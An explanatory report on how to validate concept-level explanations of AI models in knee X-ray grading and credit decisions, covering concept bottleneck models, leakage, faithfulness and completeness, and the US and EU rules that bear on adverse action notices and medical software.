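# Validating concept-level explanations of AI models used in medicine and credit

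## What is a concept-level explanation, and what does it claim?

A concept-level explanation accounts for an AI model's output in terms of *concepts*, which are properties that people have names for. "Bone spurs" is a concept in reading knee X-rays, and "short credit history" is one in lending. The *concept set* is the list of concepts that an explanation may use.

The idea comes from explainable AI, a field that developed around neural networks. These models turn an input into an output through layers of unlabelled numbers called activations. A radiologist can see that a network graded a knee as severely arthritic, but not whether a bone spur affected the grade. Concepts appeal to practitioners in medicine and credit because they already reason in named findings. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review of the medical literature, gives the example of a "spiculated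 margin", the spiky outline of some tumours. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that when a bank declines an applicant on a credit score, it has to explain which features of the credit record account for the score.

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes how the model actually reached its output. A set of concepts is *complete* if it captures all the information in the input that the decision needs. An auditor has to establish both, and how hard that is depends on how the developer introduced concepts into the model.

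### From X-ray to grade

Radiologists had terms for grading osteoarthritis of the knee long before anyone trained a neural network to do it. They use the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe). The medical review *Osteoarthritis* gives the criteria. Grade 2 means definite bone spurs and minimal narrowing of the joint space. At grade 3, the spurs are moderate, the narrowing is definite, and the bone under the cartilage shows some hardening (sclerosis). At grade 4, the spurs are very large and the joint space is severely narrow or gone.

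Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built that vocabulary into a model. A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) has two parts. The input $x$, here the pixels of the X-ray, goes into a concept encoder $g$, a neural network that outputs a score for each concept. The scores go into a label predictor $f$, which outputs the grade:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

The predictor $f$ receives only the concept scores, which is why the model is called a "bottleneck". The knee model has ten scores, for narrowing, spurs and sclerosis at different places in the joint, and its $f$ is a small three-layer network. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on CBMs. In most of them, $f$ is a weighted sum, which lets a reader see how much each concept counts.

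Suppose that $g$ gives a knee high scores for narrowing and for a spur on the tibia, and that $f$ turns these into a grade of 3. A radiologist looks at the image and recognises the "spur" as an artefact. She sets that score to zero, and $f$ recomputes the grade as 2. This is an *intervention*, in which someone replaces a predicted concept value and observes how the decision changes. It changes a number inside the model, not the knee itself. Koh and colleagues stress that a concept need not cause the outcome. Swelling could predict arthritis very well even if inducing swelling in a patient would never cause the disease.

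Training such a model takes images labeled with both a grade and concepts, and the finished explanation does not show the choices behind those labels. Koh and colleagues used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of people with or at risk of the disease, in which radiologists had assessed 18 features besides the grade. The researchers dropped eight of these features, including cysts and calcium deposits in the cartilage, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training images. A doctor therefore can't conclude that a knee has no cysts because the model's explanation doesn't mention them. The radiologists had assessed most features only in participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some point. For everyone else, the researchers assumed these features were absent and set their values to zero.

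### What passes through the bottleneck

*Hard* concepts pass on only yes or no. *Soft* concepts pass on a probability, a score or a vector (a list of numbers), and most of the models in the survey by Knab and colleagues use such continuous values. When concepts are binary, Koh and colleagues have the encoder output a logit, an unbounded number that a standard formula converts to a probability between 0 and 1. In two of their three training schemes, $f$ receives the logit itself. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses a general notation in which the encoder represents each concept by $m$ numbers, and a separate scoring function condenses them into the probability that the user sees. The user and the predictor may get the same information when $m = 1$, but in designs with a larger $m$, the user reads "bone spur, 0.9" while $f$ uses the whole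 vector.

The distinction matters because a soft value can carry information beyond the concept. Scores of 0.81 and 0.84 both mean "probably a spur", but the difference between them could give $f$ information about the patient's age or the X-ray machine. Researchers call this extra information *leakage* and have devised several ways to measure it.

How much surplus there is depends partly on how the developer trained the two parts. In *independent* training, $g$ learns to predict the radiologists' concept labels from images, and $f$ separately learns to predict the grade from the radiologists' own labels. The two meet only when the model goes into use, so $f$ has had no chance to pick up quirks in the scores of $g$. In *sequential* training the developer fits $g$ first and then trains $f$ on the scores that $g$ outputs, which lets $f$ adapt to the errors in them. *Joint* training adjusts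 both at once to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong grades for image $i$, $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong scores for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the scheme approaches sequential training. As it shrinks to zero, the concept labels lose all influence and what remains is an ordinary network whose middle layer happens to have ten units. Models from either end of that range have the same diagram. An auditor who wants to know what "bone spur" stands for inside a jointly trained model should therefore ask for $\lambda$.

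Some models also have a *residual*, a part that carries information to the decision outside the named concepts. Developers often add one when they doubt the assumption behind a strict CBM, which Knab and colleagues spell out, that the input adds nothing further about the outcome once the concepts are known. *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that condenses narrowing, spurs and sclerosis into 50 measurements. One classifier, the "audit" path, uses only those measurements. The deployed predictor combines them with 768 numbers that a second network computes directly from the image. An explanation of the audit path therefore describes a different model from the one that grades the patient. Irfan and colleagues separately examine how far the deployed predictor depends on the measurements.

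### Concepts for models that have none

Many developers already have a trained model and don't want to rebuild it. They can use a *post hoc concept explanation*, which is fitted to a model that was trained without concepts.

The best-known technique is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, an analyst gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. The direction perpendicular to its dividing boundary, $v$, represents "striped". For each zebra picture, the analyst computes the directional derivative $\nabla h \cdot v$, which is how fast the network's zebra score $h$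 would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this number is positive. Even a random collection of pictures yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the fit, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from one half. The result describes a whole class rather than a single patient, and it counts how often the concept raises the class score, regardless of how much.

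A post hoc bottleneck uses similar directions to build a new decision rule. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) freeze a trained network and assemble a bank of concept directions. For skin lesions, they used eight concepts, such as "blue-whitish veil", and fitted each direction with 50 pairs of images from a separate dataset. If $e$ is the network's internal summary of an image and $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, the concept score is $\langle e, v_i\rangle / \lVert v_i\rVert^2$, the extent to which $e$ points along $v_i$. A sparse weighted sum of the scores gives the diagnosis. If the concepts are not enough for the task, a hybrid version adds a residual predictor that uses $e$ directly. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) write that concept labels usually come from other datasets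 or from vision-language models such as CLIP, which links images to text. Using either source saves doctors' time, but it means that no expert has labelled the concepts in the images used for the task.

Other methods start without a list of concepts. The procedure in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) cuts the images of a class into segments, groups segments that look alike to a neural network, discards outliers and ranks the groups by TCAV score. For police vans, one group shows asphalt. More recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's internal summary of an input as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which they can rebuild the summary. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) treat each entry in the list as a candidate concept and name it after the closest match among 20,000 common English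 words. Adding a linear classifier on top produces a bottleneck model. *Glyph* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to clinical data, with a dictionary of 8,192 features, and joins the results from images, reports and laboratory values into one vector per sample. All these methods name concepts only after finding them, and each name is a guess about what the entry responds to. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity does not guarantee that an entry matches anything a person would recognise.

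### How this differs from a heatmap or an importance score

A heatmap colours the pixels that most affected the output, so it shows where the evidence is but not what it is. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) warns that the viewer may see one thing in the highlighted area while the model responds to another. A highlight at the edge of the knee joint could equally indicate a bone spur, a narrow gap or a technician's marker. A concept explanation names one of these, which makes it more informative but also easier to get wrong. The two methods can be combined, as in *Show and Tell* (2025), where the model outputs each concept's contribution and a map of where the concept appears.

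Feature-importance scores are harder to distinguish from concept explanations in credit, because the inputs to a scoring model often have names already. A score for "use of available credit" reads much like a concept explanation, but its meaning depends on a comparison. According to *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, an attribution method divides up the gap between a declined applicant's score and the scores of applicants who passed, and the leading factor can change with the choice of passing applicants. The attribution does not measure how much a characteristic adds to the prediction of default once the rest of the record is known. Concept contributions also depend on a comparison. *Show and Tell* first rescales each concept score by its average and spread in the training data, so a contribution is relative to a typical training image.

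### Four claims

An explanation can be convincing without accurately describing how a model reached its prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls this accuracy faithfulness and separates it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. It suggests that the worst case may be a judge who trusts a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use indirect tests, which do not always agree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

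A set of concepts can be complete in two senses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, call a set complete if the concept scores alone are enough to recover the model's predictions. For Espinosa Zarlenga, completeness concerns the outcome in the world, so given the concepts $C$, the input $X$ should hold almost no further information about the label $Y$, or $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$. If a model ignores cysts, a set that omits them could be complete in the first sense but not the second. In either sense, a list of important concepts can be far from complete. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts are present, each with a probability of one half. Every concept matters, but a person who knows whether each concept except one is present can still only guess the output.

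Anyone who offers a concept explanation makes four claims, and each can be false without making the model's predictions less accurate. Suppose a lender's model predicts default from a year of bank transactions through four concepts: short credit history, high use of credit, recent missed payment and irregular income. It predicts default as well as the lender's best model without concepts. The lender uses it to turn down a nurse who works through a staffing agency, and gives "irregular income" as the reason.

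*The concepts match their names.* The nurse receives the same sum every week, but the score for irregular income rose because the payer's name contains the word "agency". Most past borrowers with such payers had irregular incomes and defaulted more often. The score therefore matches human labels most of the time, so its *concept accuracy* is high, but it lacks *grounding* because it does not rest on the dates and amounts that would show irregular income. Accuracy at the final task is even weaker evidence that concepts match their names. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a classifier can recover a network's original activations from randomly drawn concept directions, and so predict just as well with meaningless concept names.

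*The decision follows from the concepts as stated.* Suppose now that the score is sound, but the lender takes its reasons from a table of fixed weights that approximates the label predictor. The predictor itself counts irregular income only when credit use is high, and the nurse's credit use is low, so an intervention that sets her income to "regular" would not change the refusal. The table plays no part in the prediction, so its errors don't affect the model's predictions.

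The explanation also claims that nothing outside the listed concepts had much influence on the decision. This can be false even if irregular income did count a little. Perhaps the developer had added a residual, which lets information bypass the concepts, and through it the model picked up the neighbourhood where the nurse shops. The neighbourhood then counted for more than irregular income but appears nowhere in the explanation. Using it may even have improved accuracy. A strict bottleneck has no residual, but if its concept scores are soft (graded rather than yes or no), they could leak the same information. When a concept set is incomplete, the missing information is either lost, which lowers accuracy, or reaches the output through a residual, leakage or something similar. An auditor who finds high accuracy despite obvious gaps in the concept set therefore has reason to check for these.

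*A reader can use the result.* Even if the earlier claims hold, the nurse may receive a notice that reads "irregular income: 0.71". She cannot tell whether 0.71 is a probability, which months it covers, or what would have to change before she applies again. A loan officer checking the notice against her bank statements needs a definition of "irregular", and an auditor needs the same definition applied to thousands of applicants.

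## What do the rules for credit and medical AI require of an explanation?

In the United States, the lender in that example must give the nurse an *adverse action notice*, a statement of its reasons for turning her down. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which implements it. The US rules on medical software concern what a doctor needs to know about a recommendation. European law contains duties of both kinds. Lawmakers wrote nearly all of these rules without concept-level explanations in mind, so working out which of the four claims each rule concerns takes some interpretation.

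### The reasons a US lender must give

Regulation B, at 12 CFR 1002.9(b)(2), requires the lender to give specific principal reasons for the refusal. It is not enough to say that the applicant missed a qualifying score or fell short of internal standards. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that relies on a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason.

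This rule covers much of what an auditor means by a faithful explanation. The lender may not name a concept that played no part in the decision, as the nurse's lender did when it took "irregular income" from a table of fixed weights. It also may not omit a large influence from outside the listed concepts, such as the neighbourhood where she shops. But the ban on omissions applies only to the principal reasons for one refusal. A concept set can lack much of the information about default and still contain every principal reason for refusing a particular applicant, so the rule does not require completeness in either technical sense.

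The lender must also disclose the actual reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness (the commentary's example is "age of automobile"). A developer who replaces an odd but influential concept with one that sounds more sensible therefore makes the notice less compliant with the law.

Accuracy matters for the names of concepts too. In an appendix of sample forms, the CFPB warns lenders against ticking the closest reason on the list. For example, a lender that counts references from banks but ignores those from finance companies should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". This discrepancy is much smaller than the one in the nurse's case, where the notice reads "irregular income" but the model responded to the word "agency" in her payer's name.

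The lender might reply that its label predictor did score a quantity called "irregular income", but this defence looks weak. The lender must describe the factor accurately as well as name one that the system scored, and labelling a number "irregular income" does not make it measure irregularity. The reply is literally true in a strict bottleneck, though, and the commentary does not define "factor" for a model with several layers. A lender that fits concepts to an existing model, and keeps using that model to make decisions, cannot give this reply because the model never took the concept scores as inputs.

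A lender has to rank the factors to find the principal reasons, and the commentary describes two acceptable methods without requiring either. In both, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below the average, which can be taken over applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark or over all applicants. A lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either.

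These methods can disagree. Suppose the nurse's lender adds up points for its four concepts and requires 200 to pass:

| Concept | Nurse's points | Average just above the pass mark | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 30 | 55 | 25 | 48 | 18 |
| Use of credit | 50 | 45 | −5 | 50 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 60 | 60 | 0 | 62 | 2 |
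| Regularity of income | 20 | 42 | 22 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 202 | | 210 | |

The applicant's main problem is her short credit history if she is compared with people who barely passed, but her income if she is compared with all applicants. Both rankings are lawful, so a reviewer cannot mark a notice wrong merely because another accepted method ranks a different reason first. The results of attribution methods also depend on the comparison group.

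Both methods also assume that each factor has its own score, which is true when the label predictor is a weighted sum. If the predictor instead counts irregular income only when credit use is high, the effect depends on both concepts together, and the lender has to decide how to divide it between them before applying either method.

Under the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. "Regularity of income" might therefore be a sufficient reason in a notice, even though it would not tell the nurse which months the lender looked at or what the lender would accept as regular.

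Many lenders combine a model with a loan officer's judgement. The reasons they give for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed, or from both stages if the score fell in a grey band and an officer refused the application after reviewing it. An auditor should therefore establish whether the model, the officer or both led to the refusal before testing any explanation. If the applicant passed the scoring stage, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the score would explain the wrong decision. Lenders that buy in a credit score must disclose the key factors behind it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but this does not satisfy their duty to give reasons for the refusal.

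### After the CFPB withdrew its circular

The commentary predates modern machine learning, but the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) explains how the duty applies to complex algorithms. The requirement is the same whatever technology a lender uses. Lenders may not use a model to refuse credit if they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for the refusals, and failing to understand their own methods is no defence. In a footnote, the bureau adds that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

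The bureau also drew on court decisions that give the notice two purposes. Lenders who know they will have to explain their decisions have less room to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake. A notice that misstates the model's reasons defeats both purposes. For example, if the notice wrongly gives the nurse's reason as "irregular income", she will send payslips that show the same sum every week, and the model will refuse her again.

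The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute, Regulation B and the official commentary remain in place, and none of them makes an exception for complex models. Another circular, 2023-03, dealt with lenders that rely on the checklist in the sample forms. Its central point does not depend on the circular, because the same point is already in the appendix to Regulation B.

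Without the footnote, a lender that uses post hoc methods could argue that the commentary permits various methods for selecting reasons and doesn't mention validating an approximation. An applicant's lawyer could answer that the commentary permits choosing among factors that the system scored, not estimating what those factors were, and that a lender who has never checked an approximation has no basis for calling its reasons accurate. The applicant's argument fits the wording better, but a court that accepted it would now do so without the bureau's support.

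### Guidance on banks' models

On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance to banks on managing the risks of their models, jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), effective validation includes checking a model's "conceptual soundness" and analysing its outcomes. Conceptual soundness concerns whether a model's design suits its purpose, so a bank's validators could reasonably ask whether the concepts in an explanation mean what their names suggest and whether the model's decision depends on them.

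The agencies state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. Regulation B still binds banks and other lenders.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". They promised to seek information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". The exclusion could matter for concept models. A bottleneck model that scores a year of transactions is a conventional statistical model and falls within the guidance. But if the developer used a large language model to read the transactions and supply the concept labels, the labeling would seem to fall outside the guidance, even though the meaning of every concept would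 depend on it.

### European data protection law

In the European Union, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people who face certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the computation would be enough, because the customer could not be expected to understand them. A company that regards the information as a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

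The words "actually applied" concern whether the decision was made the way the explanation describes, and the demand for intelligible information concerns whether the reader can understand it. The judgment gives less guidance on omissions. The Court did not want every step explained, so a company must leave things out, but the ruling sets no limit on how much weight an omitted factor may carry.

The Court also suggested that the company could explain a decision by telling the person how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. This resembles an intervention on a concept, but the two can give opposite answers. Setting "irregular income" to zero inside a bottleneck shows how the label predictor uses that score. To tell the nurse what would have changed the outcome, a lender would have to alter her transactions and run the whole model again. Her payments were already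 regular, so more regular ones would have made no difference, but a payer with another name might have got her the loan.

The right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, but it can still apply when a loan officer signs the refusal. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The law may change, since Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that a proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament.

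### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems and uses different rules to classify credit and medical systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing the creditworthiness of individuals. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices. An AI system that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

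Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough that its *deployers*, the organisations that use it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Both articles address what a loan officer or radiologist can do with an explanation. They require faithfulness only by implication, because nobody can interpret an output correctly from a false account of how the model produced it.

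Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the duties for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for medical devices and other products under Annex I move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

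Medical devices remain under the high-risk rules, and the law firm Reed Smith notes that only machinery was removed. But a new Article 2(13) could reduce the duties on device makers, because it allows the European Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 where a product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify when those limits apply. Until it does, the maker of a system that grades knee X-rays cannot know whether Articles 13 and 14 will apply to it in full.

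Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, consolidated text). The decision must be based on the output of a system listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient whose X-ray went through a grading system has no such right, because diagnostic devices are high-risk through Annex I. Emergency triage systems, however, are in Annex III. "Main elements" is close to Regulation B's "principal reasons", but Article 86 has no equivalent of the rule that the reasons must describe factors actually scored.

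Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides the right to an explanation. For a credit applicant, that law could be the GDPR or the 2023 consumer credit directive, which gives consumers a right to an explanation when a lender's assessment involves automated processing. Article 86 therefore has a rather small role in lending.

The date when Article 86 begins to apply is unclear. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF confirms that the general date of 2 August 2026 did not move, so the right appears to exist already. However, the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so a lender could argue that no high-risk credit systems exist before December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of a system that was on the market before the new date only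 if someone significantly changes its design after that date. Read literally, this exempts every credit model that private lenders use today from Article 86 as well.

An applicant could reply that the recital on this exemption discusses certification and design changes, which are matters for developers, and that legislators would have listed the right to an explanation if they had wanted to postpone it. The literal reading seems stronger insofar as Article 111(2) refers to "this Regulation" as a whole. Until a court decides, an applicant in the EU can more safely rely on the GDPR.

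Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Kowalski summarises them, only a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls under Annex III. A credit system that falls under Annex III therefore stays there even if a loan officer is involved between the model and the applicant. The Commission expected to publish the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### What a US doctor must be able to review

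The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, but a 2016 statute excludes some decision-support software from that category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) describes the four criteria for exclusion, two of which bear on explanations. The software must not analyse a medical image or certain kinds of signal. It must also be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

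The knee model fails the image criterion, so it is a device however good its explanations are. One of the FDA's examples distinguishes between tasks that match the two parts of a concept bottleneck. Software that proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings, based on clinical guidelines, can avoid enforcement if a professional reviews and finalises the result. If the software also derives the findings from the image, it is a device that the FDA intends to oversee. A label predictor $f$ that works from the radiologist's own concept labels might therefore stay outside regulation, but an encoder $g$ that reads the X-ray cannot. Even $f$ would need support from accepted sources such as the Kellgren-Lawrence criteria. Weights learned from data do not automatically provide that support.

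The criterion on independent review matters more for tools that work from a patient's record, such as one that estimates the risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and blood pressure. The FDA recommends that developers describe the general logic or methods in plain language, along with the data and the results of validation studies. The output should also alert the doctor to missing or unexpected input values. The agency considers it helpful if doctors can see how the logic was applied to the individual patient, and the inputs should not omit material information. Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the criterion, because a doctor would have no time for review and would be more inclined to follow the software.

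Concept-level explanations suit these recommendations well because the FDA wants doctors to be able to understand the basis of a recommendation independently. But the agency proposes checking this with usability tests, which measure whether doctors understand an explanation. A plausible explanation that misdescribes the model could easily pass. A developer would need other evidence to show that the doctor is reviewing the real basis of the recommendation.

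The guidance is not binding, although the statute behind it is. In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles for software that does count as a device. The principles cover communicating a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available". A manufacturer that can't report anything intelligible about the logic could follow them without explaining individual outputs.

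### The absence of a numerical test

None of these texts sets a numerical test of faithfulness or completeness. Their coverage of the four claims is also uneven:

| Rule | Concepts match their names | Decision follows from them | Nothing of weight left out | Reader can use the result | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B and commentary | Yes, through accurate description | Yes | Principal reasons only | Very little | In force |
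| US guidance on bank models | Possibly, as conceptual soundness | Possibly, as conceptual soundness | No specific duty | No | Not enforceable |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | By implication | Yes | No clear limit | Yes | In force, amendment proposed |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | By implication | By implication | By implication | Yes, for staff | From December 2027 (credit) and August 2028 (devices) |
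| AI Act, Article 86 | By implication | By implication | Main elements only | Yes | Formally since August 2026, reach uncertain |
| FDA, independent review | Doctors must understand the inputs | In part | No material information missing from inputs | Yes | Statute binding, guidance not |

The methods for ranking reasons under Regulation B come closest to specifying a calculation, but they select reasons without testing them. The CFPB also sets no numerical threshold for "substantially similar". Article 15 of the AI Act will require developers to declare accuracy levels and metrics for a system's outputs, but not for its explanations.

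A numerical threshold would make reviews easier to compare, but it would fit poorly with the duties lenders owe to individual applicants. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applicants a year and its explanation method finds the right principal reasons 98% of the time. That accuracy would be impressive in a research paper, but the lender would still send 2,000 inaccurate notices a year.

Regulation B excuses an "inadvertent error" in a notice, meaning an unintentional mechanical, electronic or clerical error that occurred despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. A lender that had tested its explanations could try to rely on this exception. But it would have trouble calling a 2% error rate inadvertent if it expected that rate from its tests, particularly if they also showed which kinds of applicant were likely to receive the wrong reasons.

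## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

Developers usually defend a concept's name by reporting concept accuracy, which can be high for reasons unrelated to the concept. If bone spurs appear in 5% of a hospital's knee X-rays, a predictor that always answers "no spur" is right 95% of the time. An auditor can catch this predictor by checking how many of the real spurs it found. A predictor is harder to catch if it finds most of the spurs by responding to something else in the image.

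### Right answers from the wrong evidence

Much of the research on this problem uses photographs of birds. The CUB dataset contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with labels for attributes such as wing colour. The labels were inconsistent, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave all its photographs the same concept labels. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) checked 17 of these concepts and found that the labels for individual photographs matched the species-level labels only 57.5% of the time. For example, a bird from a yellow-bellied species is labelled as having a yellow belly even when a branch hides it. A network could therefore reach near-perfect concept accuracy by recognising the species and outputting its labels. Confusing two similar species would lower its concept accuracy only slightly, because they share most attributes.

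Concepts can also stand in for one another. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, prove a bound on how well this can work. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly, and $s$ of their values each predict a further concept with an error of at most $\alpha$. If each value occurs in at least a share $\beta$ of the images, some predictor of the further concept uses only the known concepts and has an error of at most

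$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

If the $s$ clues occur independently, the second term is the chance that none of them is present. With ten clues, $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the bound is just under 5%. A predictor could then name the colour of a bird's tail correctly in 95% of photographs without using the tail.

Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* that a bottleneck model can predict concepts accurately without relying on the relevant parts of the image. They trained one design of model twice, once with only concept and class labels and once with outlines of the relevant parts as well. They then located the point in each image that contributed most to a concept's score, and counted a hit if a 90-pixel square around that point touched the right part. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds assembled from interchangeable parts, the outlines raised the hit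 rate from 33% to nearly 100%, while the average precision of the concept predictions rose only from 99.0% to 99.4%. Across six datasets, the outlines raised the hit rate by 35 to 81 percentage points but barely changed the quality of the concept predictions, so an auditor who saw only the concept scores could not have told the two versions apart.

### How good are the labels?

Every measure of concept accuracy treats somebody's labels as the truth, so an auditor first needs to know how well qualified people agree with each other. Raw agreement suffers from the same problem with rare findings as accuracy does. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

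$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two radiologists each mark cysts in 50 of 1,000 X-rays, but only 20 of those X-rays are the same. They agree on 94% of the images, yet $\kappa$ is 0.37. A model that matched one radiologist's labels perfectly would miss 30 of the 50 X-rays in which the other saw cysts.

Dermatology has some of the best-documented concept labels. Two dermatologists drew up the concept list for *SkinCon* (2023), a dataset of skin disease images, from the standard vocabulary of their field. They gave the labellers no detailed definitions, reasoning that dermatologists already learn the terms in training. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 images of melanomas and moles and marked the region that showed each feature. At least two dermatologists labelled each lesion.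 However, they knew the diagnosis, which could have led them to mark features they expected to see. The researchers also counted a feature as present if any one dermatologist had marked it. This is reasonable for training a model, but it hides the disagreements that an auditor wants to measure.

Labels from people without specialist training are cheaper and less consistent. *ENHANCE (ENriching Health data by ANnotations of Crowd and Experts)* (2021) compared ratings of skin lesions' asymmetry, border and colour from students, crowd workers and an algorithm, and found weak to moderate agreement between them.

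More labellers do not help if they all make the same mistake. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, tested whether SkinCon's labels depend on the patient's skin tone. They removed near-duplicate images, which left 2,217, and fitted a regression for each concept $k$:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(C_{ik}=1) = \alpha_{k,d(i)} + \beta_k D_i$$

Here $C_{ik}$ is the label for image $i$, $D_i$ is 1 for dark skin and 0 for light skin, and each disease $d$ has its own baseline $\alpha_{k,d}$. The odds ratio $e^{\beta_k}$ therefore compares dark skin with light skin among patients who have the same disease. For erythema (redness) it was 0.17, so the odds that the labellers recorded redness on dark skin were about one-sixth of those on light skin. They recorded darkened patches more often on dark skin, with an odds ratio of 6.2. Papules and scale, which do not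 depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

Redness is harder to see on dark skin in a photograph, so Li and colleagues think missed cases are the most plausible explanation for the erythema result. The difference in darkened patches may be partly real, because inflammation more often leaves such patches on darker skin. A comparison with independent captions could not show whether the labellers had missed redness, partly because the dermatologists who checked those captions saw the same photographs.

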